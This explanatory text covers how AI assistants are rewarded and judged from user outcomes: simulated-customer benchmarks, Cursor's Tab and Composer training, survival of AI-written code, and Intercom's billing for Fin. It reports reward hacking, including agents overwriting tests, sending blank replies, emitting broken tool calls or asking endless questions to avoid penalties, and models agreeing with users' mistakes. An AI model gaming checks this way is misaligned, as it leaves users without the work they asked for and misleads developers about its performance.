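Models have improved a great deal since then. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on customer-service cases that also come with tools and written policies. On a 100-point scale of task completion, Gemini 3.8 scored 94, GPT-5.6 Sol 89, Claude Opus 5.5 86 and GPT-6 Astra 83, while the lowest-ranked model, MiniMax M3, scored 23. The cases differ from those in τ-bench, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

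Newer benchmarks still simulate the customer but set harder tasks. *T1-Bench* (2026) includes tasks that span several service domains. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI developer has to build a company's customer-service agent for a client with requirements, using the company's records and an existing codebase. The benchmark scores the developer by running the finished agent with simulated users that the developer has not seen. Shi and colleagues found that the AI developers communicated almost nothing to the client and shipped the first design that ran.

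### Getting credit to the early turns

The check gives one score after the last turn, but training has to adjust every reply. The simplest method is to run the same task several times and compare the runs. Say the assistant attempts the Davis task eight times and passes four. Subtracting the average score from each run's score gives +0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure, and training assigns that number to every action in the run. If the assistant looked up the cheaper chairs early in five runs, and four of those passed, the early lookup totals 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, while a greeting that opened all eight runs totals zero. Training therefore makes the early lookup more common.

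Learning this way is slow, and the policy learns nothing from a task if all eight runs pass or all eight fail. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to tool use over many turns with a user in the loop, and evaluates the method on τ-bench and τ²-bench.

A developer can instead estimate what each reply is likely to lead to, as Zhang and colleagues did for clarifying questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the idea to any reply. The assistant drafts a reply, a simulated user answers it, and the two continue for a few turns. The system scores the resulting conversation, and the average over several such continuations becomes the reward for the original reply. The score for a conversation is

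R = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J

In this formula, S measures how well the final document, program or answer matches a reference. The middle term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the text the user has to read and write. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

Once a conversation reaches the penalty cap, more text adds no further penalty. Where S is at most 1, a correct answer at the cap scores no higher than an empty conversation, apart from J. The J term also brings engagement back into the objective, though measured by a judge's opinion instead of a message count, and the token penalty works against it.

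In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply is a complete program that makes several unstated assumptions, and the other asks about the user's preferences first. If the system scores only the reply, both get 0 because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. If it simulates two or three turns before scoring, the question scores much higher because the user's answers lead to a correct program.

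The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in this way. In simulation, the best version solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model when prompted to ask questions. On programming tasks, the pass rate rose from 11% to 13%. The rating for interactivity rose far more, from 62 to 92 on document editing. J rewards much the same quality, so the model may have partly learned what language-model judges score highly. On separate questions, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

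Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% compared with the untrained model, and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with that model and by 15.6% compared with the prompted one. This is better evidence than the simulations, but participants rated the document and the interaction themselves, so there was no end state to check. They also had to complete at least eight turns, so the study shows that they got through a required conversation faster, but not whether they would have finished in fewer turns.

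### A payments company's assistant

*How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used first with simulated customers and then with real ones. The payments company Ant International had been answering merchants' questions with a chain of specialised models, which the team replaced with a single model. They first trained it on the company's business knowledge and procedures, then ran reinforcement learning on whole conversations with a user simulator. The simulator played 3,000 customer profiles, built on personas from past service conversations. A reward model scored each conversation on 20 dimensions covering accuracy, procedure, security and tone, and the reward was a weighted average of those scores.

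In A/B tests lasting several weeks, the share of inquiries that the assistant resolved without passing them to staff rose from 64.3% to 83.3%, and response time fell from 18.7 to 8 seconds. These are the company's own figures and compare the old chain with the new model after all of its training, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. For that step alone, Tong and colleagues report that the smaller of two models improved from 81 to 95 on a weighted average that also served as the reward. A rise in that average shows that the training ran as intended, but not that more merchants had their problems solved.

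The training also pushes the model to use its own knowledge before handing an inquiry to staff, so some of the increase in the resolution rate could come from merchants who gave up.

Reinforcement learning also made the model more likely to agree with users' mistakes, because agreement earned higher satisfaction scores. The team had to reward justified refusals and let any compliance violation override the other scores.

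### The agent that did nothing

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which uses τ-bench, says the database comparison captures both whether an agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues had already shown in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent can pass without doing either. Their agent, which returned an empty response to everything, passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks.

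Many airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the assistant should look up the ticket, see the rule and decline. The database should then remain unchanged, so an agent that stays silent gets full marks if the task requires no particular text in the reply. An agent that printed out all the data did slightly better, scoring 40% and 9.6%, because the text check only looks for the required strings.

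This makes low scores hard to interpret. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 30% on 50 of the airline tasks with one general-purpose set-up, less than Zhu and colleagues' silent agent scored.

The same fault can change an assistant's behaviour in training. A weak policy that passes 30% of the tasks when it tries to complete them would earn more reward by sending only blank messages. The impossible tasks are meant to test whether an assistant can refuse correctly, but the check gives a blank message the same reward as an explanation of the fare rules.

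A developer can fix this by requiring something that only a competent refusal contains. τ²-bench lets task writers require, for instance, that the assistant identified the cause of the problem or that certain actions appear in the record. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting trivial agents' scores and writing a solver to prove that every task can be completed.

They also found faults in other benchmarks. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without fixing anything. The checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, cover only the parts of the machine that matter to the task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass. τ-bench avoids that problem because it compares the entire database.

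### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Barres and colleagues had pairs of annotators read conversations from τ²-bench and mark the simulator's mistakes.

| Tasks | Conversations read | Simulator error of any kind | Error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecoms | 50 | 16% | 6% |

At these rates, a flawless assistant would score only about 87% on the airline tasks, and training would penalize it for the simulator's mistakes on the rest. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecoms to the mock phone, which limits what the simulated customer can see and do, so that less depends on written instructions.

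The annotators judged whether the simulator followed its instructions and kept the conversation natural and consistent. A simulator can do both and still behave differently from real customers. Tong and colleagues could compare simulated users with real ones because their system also served real customers. They mixed 1,000 simulated conversations with real ones and asked customer-service experts to label each user as human, robot or uncertain. The experts chose "human" or "uncertain" for 95.8% of the simulated users and 96.7% of the real ones. But in live tests, the simulator's satisfaction agreed with real users' behaviour hardly better than chance (κ = 0.0446, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 10% of real conversations went to a human agent, compared with 1.7% of simulated ones.

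The simulator wrote like a customer but was much more patient. An assistant that trains with it rarely sees a user give up after an hour, as the student with the printer did, so it learns little about when to stop suggesting fixes and hand the problem to a human. Tong and colleagues concluded that a simulator must be explicitly trained to get impatient, complain and demand a human.

PersonaChatBench varies the customer while keeping the task the same. On 132 customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 95% of conversations with customers who doubted themselves and 72% of those with customers who asked for reasons. Across the benchmark, requests for reasons sometimes led assistants to escalate cases unnecessarily. A developer who trained with a single agreeable customer would not discover this problem. A language model audited the simulated users in five domains and judged about 96% of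 conversations valid, but Deng and colleagues note that a simulator that follows a persona is not necessarily equivalent to a person.

### Travellers who weren't ready to book

A check can work as designed and still reward something the user did not want. In PersonaChatBench's travel tasks, a simulated traveller needs help with two parts of a trip, and the assistant can record one choice for each. Each part scores 1, 0.8 or 0 depending on the option recorded, or 0 if none is recorded, and the *choice reward* is the average of the two scores. Separately, a language model judges whether the assistant met the needs the traveller expressed during the conversation, such as a comparison of options or shorter replies.

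Across 19 models, those with a higher choice reward tended to do worse on needs (rank correlation −0.63). GPT-6 Astra scored 94 on needs and 44 on the choice reward, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85 and 87.

The choice reward depended mostly on whether the assistant recorded a choice at all. Models recorded between about 41% and 93% of choices, while the average credit for a recorded choice varied only between 84% and 96%. In one conversation, Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car although the traveller had asked to keep it provisional, and it earned full task credit but no credit for needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first on the same task and earned full credit for both.

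To find the source of the conflict, Deng and colleagues removed one need at a time and recalculated the correlation. Removing one need weakened it to −0.27, while removing any other left it between −0.60 and −0.73. That need belongs to the "concise decider" persona, who wants a brief reason and a chance to respond before the assistant makes an irrevocable choice. Every recorded choice in the benchmark is irrevocable, so an assistant that records one too soon violates the need but can still earn the reward. An assistant that respects the need often waits, and in 32% of the conversations where the judge was satisfied, the assistant never recorded a choice and earned 0.

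The average choice reward was 69 when the assistant violated this need and 50 when the assistant satisfied it. But among conversations in which the assistant recorded both choices, the average was 95 when it satisfied the need and 91 when it didn't. Satisfying the need therefore lowered the reward by delaying the choice, not by leading to worse choices. The need also had a large influence because the simulated travellers expressed it in 93% of the cases where it applied, compared with 14% and 2% for the same persona's other two needs.

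This explanation is plausible but tentative. The analysis was exploratory, and with only 19 models, the 95% interval for the weakened correlation runs from −0.69 to 0.24. Deng and colleagues call the drop uncertain. The benchmark's rules put the reward in conflict with this one need, but how much that conflict contributes to the overall correlation is less certain.

An assistant trained on the choice reward alone would learn to book before the traveller is ready. This would sometimes lower even the choice reward, because 36% of the choices assistants recorded in their first reply were wrong, compared with 2% of later ones. A developer could avoid some of this by making choices reversible, or by treating a postponed decision as an open task instead of a failure.

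### Which requests a program can check

A program can check whether a request was fulfilled if the result is recorded in software and the developer can specify in advance which results are correct. Many everyday requests only partly meet these conditions.

| Request | What a program can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change a flight | The booking record | Whether the passenger agreed to the new fare |
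| Repair a program | Test results | Cases that the tests leave out |
| Stop a spreadsheet from creating dates | Cell formats and contents | Columns that should have stayed dates |
| Connect a printer | The status of a test page | A page that comes out blank |
| Explain whether a ticket qualifies for a refund | The answer, if someone has recorded the right one | Whether the traveller understood it |
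| Write a letter to parents | Length and required details | Tone and judgement |

PersonaChatBench has the same limits. It runs tests on programs and inspects the case outcome and the assistant's actions in customer service, with a language model as an additional check. For health and financial advice, it relies on written criteria. Even for programs, the tests cover only part of what people ask for. In 44% of the coding conversations that passed the tests and had a score for needs, the assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. In one of these conversations, the program worked but the assistant incorrectly explained a step the user wanted to understand.

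In a simulation, the developer also knows what the customer wants, because the developer wrote it down beforehand. An airline's live database shows which seat a passenger has, but not whether it is the one the passenger wanted.

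## Outcomes observed in real use: accepted and kept work

In real use, there is usually no correct result written down in advance, so developers have to infer it from what people do with the assistant's work. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggested line of code, and later keeps or deletes the lines they accepted. A team merges a finished change into its project, and a traveller pays for a booking or lets it lapse. Each of these actions concerns the result itself, unlike another message in a long support session. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where the editor can record what happens to every line.

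### Pressing Tab

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with three numbers: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

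0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model's expected reward is therefore positive only for suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. A developer who wanted a 40% threshold could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 instead. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. They benefited from having fewer bad ones to dismiss, but the higher rate doesn't mean the model did more of their work.

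GitHub originally trained its assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this can favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to optimise for other measures too. The acceptance rate can also rise while people accept fewer suggestions. In one update to a Copilot feature that suggests edits, GitHub reported a 26.5% higher acceptance rate and 24.5% fewer suggestions shown, which works out to about 4.5% fewer accepted suggestions.

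A developer also has to decide when a suggestion counts as rejected. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. Its editor plug-in reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. If someone spends twelve seconds reading a long function before accepting it, the plug-in still records a rejection. Training on these labels would favour suggestions that people can judge quickly, and a thirty-second limit would count some of the same rejections as acceptances. RLinf gives no reason for choosing ten seconds. Its reported improvement, from 4.5 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale, doesn't test that choice, because the team lacked enough real users and had a language model score the completions.

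The label also depends on the editor's design. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an experiment that left the model unchanged and only stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, which reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4%. A developer who compared dismissals before and after that change would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

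### After acceptance

A programmer may press Tab to accept a suggestion, run the code, find that it fails and delete it. To exclude such false accepts, GitHub counts *accepted-and-retained characters*, the accepted characters that are still in the file later.

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within fifteen minutes, after which editing dropped off steeply. They tended to either keep a completion whole or delete it entirely. A check after fifteen minutes would therefore catch many failures that a check at acceptance misses.

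The same check would not work equally well for other kinds of writing. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that writers kept 92.8% of the characters an AI inserted into their prose, while only 13.7% of the code completions that programmers accepted survived intact. The two figures measure different things, because one altered character disqualifies a code completion, and the people and tasks also differed. One plausible reason for the gap is that programmers can find faults by running the code, while writers have no similar test for a weak paragraph. The teacher's letter to parents could survive unchanged because it was good or because nobody reread it.

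Acceptance can be a better label than retention. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared Copilot usage records with a user survey and found that acceptance rate correlated better with how productive users felt than any measure of persistence did. A suggestion that someone rewrites may still have been a useful start, but it counts as a failure if the label requires unchanged code. However, the survey didn't measure whether the users' software worked.

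Counting characters also gives long suggestions an advantage. GitHub found that an early version of its reinforcement learning produced overly long completions padded with comments, and it added penalties for unnecessary comments. GitHub does not say that the reward was retention, but a retention reward would have the same weakness, because a superfluous comment doesn't stop a program from running and the programmer has little reason to remove it.

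### Merged code over months

Merging a change is a stronger signal than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, because someone has usually had a chance to review the change first. But merged work is a selective record. GitHub first trained its edit-suggestion model on merged and proposed changes from its own projects, and the model so rarely edited unfinished code that it performed worse than an ordinary language model. The training data contained the final state of each change but almost no abandoned attempts or cases where the right action was to do nothing.

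Researchers have begun to follow AI-written code after the merge using *survival analysis*, a set of methods for studying how long something lasts when some cases haven't ended yet. A line that is still unmodified when the study ends counts as having survived at least that long. Researchers usually report a *hazard ratio*, which is the rate at which people modify AI-written lines divided by the rate for human-written lines. A ratio below 1 means that the AI-written lines last longer.

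*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and found that AI-written lines were less likely to be modified over time than human-written ones (hazard ratio 0.83). Within two weeks of merging, developers had modified 9.6% of human-written lines, 12.0% of lines from the autonomous agent Devin, and 8.3% of lines from more closely supervised assistants such as Copilot.

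These figures weight every merged change equally. When every line counted equally instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. To show why weighting matters, Rahman and colleagues imagine a hundred changes. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and each of the other 99 adds ten lines that nobody touches. In that case, developers have modified 91% of the lines but only 1% of the changes.

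The reason for a modification also matters. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found no significant overall difference between AI-written and human code in 182 projects, but AI-written lines underwent corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human ones. A reward based only on whether code survives would not reflect this difference, and would also penalise good code that a team replaced to add a new feature.

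Even these comparisons depend on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis on largely the same code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed faster modification when they treated lines as independent. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 did, no more than after shuffling the labels at random. Code from the supervised agents lasted longer than human code in most versions. When they repeated Xia and Miller's design on this data, the result for corrective maintenance depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. A developer who rewards survival makes the same choices, often without testing the alternatives, and training then optimises for the chosen definition.

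### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe a system that trains on such outcomes continuously. Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor already trained it in simulated environments, but found people harder to simulate than computers. In "real-time RL", the company collects its training data from real users, in a cycle of about five hours:

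1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and the editor records their reactions.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the adjustment.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

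The short cycle keeps the data *on-policy*, meaning that the model in training is the same one that produced the data, or very nearly. As Jain explains for Tab, the training method estimates how to change the weights from

∇J = E[∇log π(*a*|*s*) · R(*s*, *a*)]

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and R is the reward. In words, the method makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward and averages over many actions. The average is correct only if the current model chose those actions. Suppose yesterday's users kept short edits more often than long ones. One update makes edits shorter, which may help. If Cursor keeps training on yesterday's data, edits become shorter still, and the data can't reveal when they are too short, because yesterday's model never wrote edits that short. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy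 even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor reported three improvements. The last column lists other changes that could have contributed to each result.

| Measure | Change | Another possible contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% | The model attempts fewer risky edits |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Users get faster replies |
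| Latency | −10.3% | The model does less work per request |

These are the company's own figures. The post doesn't state how long an edit must last to count as persistent, how many users took part or how uncertain the results are. All three measures improved, which is better evidence than an improvement in one alone, but none directly shows that users completed more tasks.

### How Composer avoided negative rewards

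Cursor also described two cases of reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in a valid format. In one case, the company originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and the model learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model would succeed at a certain task 30% of the time. A real attempt would score −0.4 on average, so training would make attempts less likely. A broken call would get no score, because Cursor discarded such examples, so it would become more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. A broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the average for a real attempt.

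The second hack involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky. With the same invented rewards, a question earns 0, which is more than the expected reward for any edit with less than a 50% chance of success. A second question also earns 0, so the reward never pushes the model to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, though the post doesn't explain how.

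Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which is reasonable because nobody asked for a suggestion. But someone who asks Composer to change a program wants an edit. One possible fix is to give a question part of the eventual edit's score, much as Zhang and colleagues' lookahead reward does. A useful question would then earn credit, but an endless series of questions would not, because it would never lead to an edit.

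### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in real-time RL but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users notice that they haven't got what they need. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each attempted hack works like a bug report.

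Cursor's two cases give this argument limited support. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but the data pipeline discarded those examples, so their reactions did not affect the reward. The trend toward clarifying questions came from training on real users' behaviour, and Cursor's staff had to stop it. The overly agreeable GPT-4o update is another counterexample, because its training included a reward based on real users' clicks. In each case the reward failed to capture what users wanted, although the argument assumes that it does.

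The argument is more convincing for faults that users notice quickly and that the company measures in more than one way. A model that only asked questions would probably produce more complaints, even if its few edits lasted. The argument is weaker for hidden faults, because a user who doesn't know about a fault keeps the code, and the retention reward counts it as a success. Xia and Miller found that AI-written code introduced 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line as human-written code.

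### Results that arrive late

Some good results take days to appear. A traveller who hasn't paid for a suggested hotel by the evening may still pay the next day. Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases that follow a click. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) describes how a model trained too early learns from data in which eventual buyers are labeled as non-buyers.

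Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, addressed this by estimating two things together: the chance *p* that a person will ever buy, and the rate λ at which eventual buyers do so. If nothing has happened by time *t*, the chance of a later purchase is

*p*e^(−λ*t*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^(−λ*t*))

Suppose 40% of travellers will eventually book the hotel an assistant suggests, and half of the remaining bookings are made every two days. After two days, 20% of travellers have booked, and each of the others still has a 0.20/0.80 = 25% chance of booking. After four days, that chance falls to about 14%. A developer who counts everyone who hasn't booked after two days as a failure would measure a 20% success rate, half the true rate. Another assistant whose customers book within hours, but only 30% of the time, would wrongly appear better.

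Yasui and Fujita correct the labels with weights instead. In this example, each booking seen by the second day would count twice, and each missing booking would count 0.75 times, which restores the true proportions of 40% and 60%. Both methods need a good estimate of the delay. Chapelle's model assumes the delay follows a particular curve, and *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) removes that assumption.

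A new edit looks like a success until someone deletes it, which may happen months later. The developer therefore has to treat the outcome as provisional, as a support team might treat a ticket that the customer can still reopen. Waiting six months for every label would make training impractical, but a *surrogate index* can predict the long-term outcome from early ones. Suppose that, in past data, 60% of the edits still present after an hour were also there after six months, and that users never restored the deleted ones. If version A's users keep 70% of its edits for an hour and version B's users keep 75%, the index predicts six-month survival of 42% for A and 45% for B.

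As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains, the method of Athey and colleagues assumes that, given the early outcomes and what the developer already knew about each case, knowing which version was used would not improve a prediction of the long-term outcome. It also assumes that the old relationship between early and late outcomes still holds. These assumptions could fail if faults in version B's code take longer to appear. If only 55% of the version B edits that lasted an hour also lasted six months, its true figure would be about 41%, slightly worse than version A's. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), however, reports that a surrogate index using one month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Optimising directly for the early revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy.

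Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work in the background and users return only every few hours. They also expect it to become clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. However, feedback that arrives after eight hours is about a model that a five-hour update cycle has already replaced, and a single judgment has to cover every step the agent took. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists training methods that make better use of longer-term signals as future work.

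### Who deserves the credit

Even work that is kept may not be entirely the assistant's own. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged changes attributed to coding agents. The agent made all the substantive edits in 67% of them, the agent and a person both contributed in 22%, and a person alone made them in 6%. A developer who counted every merge as a success for the agent would reward it for some repairs that people made.

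The share of the agent's text that survives only partly reflects how much repair the work needed. If a programmer changes "<" to "<=" in a 500-line program, almost all of the text survives, but that one character may have made the program work. People may also underestimate how much effort they spend on repairs. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that half of the surveyed developers thought AI tools hadn't changed how often they edited code, but deletions in usage logs grew by about 102 a month for AI users and 7.6 for others. These groups may have differed in other ways, and deleting code isn't always repair.

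People also keep bad work when fixing it takes too much money or effort. A passenger may fly at an inconvenient time because the airline charges more for a change than the ticket cost. A team may keep code that nobody has read closely. Xia and Miller found that AI-written code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review, by about 6% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of merges that were unreviewed.

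A user who keeps the assistant's work might have succeeded without it. A suggestion that completes the word someone is already typing gets accepted and kept, but it saves very little effort. To estimate the assistant's contribution, the developer can withhold help at random. If 800 of 1,000 people connect their printers with the assistant and 700 of 1,000 do so without it, the outcome label records 800 successes, but the assistant caused only about 100 of them. Withholding help can leave people worse off, so a developer would do this for a small share of suggestions that nobody requested. The comparison estimates the average effect but can't identify who needed the help, so it can test a reward for kept work but not replace it.

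## Silence and goodbyes as signs of completion

Many requests leave no edit or booking for a developer to check. The user reads the answer and stops writing. In the invented sessions, the accountant stopped after two good replies about the spreadsheet, and the traveller stopped after two useless ones about the refund. To label such sessions, a developer has to decide whether silence means the task was resolved.

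### Searches that end without a click

Some people leave a search results page without clicking because it has already answered them, as Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" sees the exchange rate above the links and has no reason to click. Search engineers had long treated clicks as a good sign and a lack of them as a bad one. The three researchers, who worked at Google, called a query abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They called it a *good abandonment* if the results page met the user's need.

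The researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from the United States, Japan and China and judged, from the query alone, whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. In the United States, they judged that it could or might have for 54.8% of mobile queries and 31.8% of PC queries. Japan had the lowest shares, at 32.3% and 19.0%. These are upper bounds, so the researchers also looked at the pages Google had returned. On average across the three countries, the page had clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable mobile queries and 56% of the PC ones. It hadn't answered "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", for example, so whoever typed that probably left without the fare. But the logs didn't record what people wanted or whether they got it, and all of these figures rest on the researchers' judgement.

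For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) had sixty people look up five simple facts on a phone, such as a celebrity's hair colour, and rate how satisfied they were. Users were satisfied with 148 of the 461 queries that had no click. The researchers then tested the optimistic rule that a query succeeded if the user neither clicked nor rephrased it. The rule identified 93% of the successes, but even on these short, factual questions, only 45% of the queries it accepted were successes. On 3,489 queries from a digital assistant's logs that crowd workers had labelled, 49% of the accepted queries were successes.

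To do better, Williams and colleagues used data on how people interacted with the screen. They estimated the reading time for each answer by multiplying the time it was visible by the share of the screen it filled. An answer that fills half the screen for 8 seconds and a quarter of it for another 4 has an estimated reading time of 5 seconds. In the user study, satisfaction correlated weakly with more reading time per pixel of an answer and with less swiping, but not with total time on the page. A classifier that combined these gestures with the history of the search reached 75% accuracy, compared with 61% for the optimistic rule. However, calling every query a failure would have reached 68%, and 41% of the queries the classifier labeled successful were failures.

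The researchers left out anything the search engine controls, such as whether the page shows a weather box, although including such features raised accuracy to 78%. If weather boxes predict satisfaction, a search engine that optimises the prediction may learn to show them to everyone. Leaving out such features is harder with an assistant because it writes everything on the screen, and it could increase reading time by giving longer answers.

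Smart speakers provide even less evidence because they produce no clicks or scrolling, as Hashemi, Williams and colleagues noted in *Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speaker Intelligent Assistants* (2018). The signs of failure are fairly general. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists stopping the assistant, talking over it and leaving before the exchange is complete. Recognising satisfaction often takes knowledge of the particular service, according to *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), which describes a system for Amazon's Alexa and gives 30 seconds of playback as a common sign for music and other media. Silence after "play some jazz" is informative because the system can also detect that the jazz is still playing, but an assistant that has explained a refund rule has nothing comparable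 to observe.

### How Fin counts a resolution

Customer-service departments have traditionally tracked *containment*, the share of conversations that end without a human employee taking part. Containment rises when the assistant solves more problems, but also when more people give up.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, uses a somewhat stricter count for Fin, an AI agent that answers other businesses' customers. It charges those businesses $0.99 per resolved conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page in Intercom's help centre, a resolution is *confirmed* when the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and *assumed* when the customer leaves after the answer without asking for more help. For businesses that run Fin with another company's helpdesk software, Fin's pricing page sets the threshold at 24 hours of silence, the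 same interval that Li and colleagues used for searches.

Intercom doesn't count a conversation as resolved if Fin only returned a greeting, or if Fin asked a clarifying question and the customer never replied. If a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom deducts the resolution. It also doesn't charge when Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to staff.

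Sher states outright that a frustrated customer who just leaves counts as resolved. So does a customer who asks for a person, is first asked for more information, and then stops replying. Intercom is more lenient with phone calls and doesn't charge if the caller hangs up during the transfer to staff. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* describes an agent that confirms the outcome with the customer, but also allows for a "soft" resolution in which the customer leaves without confirming anything.

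The exemption for clarifying questions is fair to the business paying the bill, but it could discourage the assistant from asking them if a developer used the count as a reward. Suppose 100 customers ask something vague, and half of those who get a wrong answer leave quietly while the other half ask for a person. If the assistant guesses and is right 40 times, 30 of the other 60 customers leave, and the count is 70. If it asks what they mean, perhaps 24 never reply, 60 get the right answer, and 8 of the remaining 16 leave, so the count is 68. Asking lowers the count by 2 even though it solves 20 more problems.

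### Wrong answers that staff correct

One of the sharpest complaints about the rule came from a company that makes photo booths and similar equipment for museums and theme parks, where a breakdown leaves impatient visitors waiting in line. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a thread on Intercom's forum, explains that when Fin sent a customer useless steps and an employee stepped in before the customer had asked for a person, Intercom counted the conversation as resolved by Fin. During a server outage, the company paid about a dollar for each customer it hurried to reassure. To avoid the charge, staff would have had to let customers try the useless steps first.

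According to bosbeest, Intercom had said the rule was meant to stop businesses from avoiding payment by interrupting Fin after every correct answer. Another user suggested looking instead for accounts where staff stepped in unusually often. Intercom's support engineers first recommended better documentation, then suggested switching Fin off during outages. One of them, Paul Byrne, eventually agreed that a business shouldn't be penalized for stepping in, and passed the thread to colleagues.

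In May 2025 Intercom announced that it would no longer bill for these conversations. Within weeks it told the forum that the announcement was a mistake and the old rule still applied. Sher's page still has it.

The disagreement affects the statistics as well as the bill. In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of conversations. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom had marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest's company judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those. That lowers the resolution rate from the reported 40% to 17.5% (7 of 40). This is one small business with unusual equipment, judging its own supplier, so the gap could be much smaller elsewhere.

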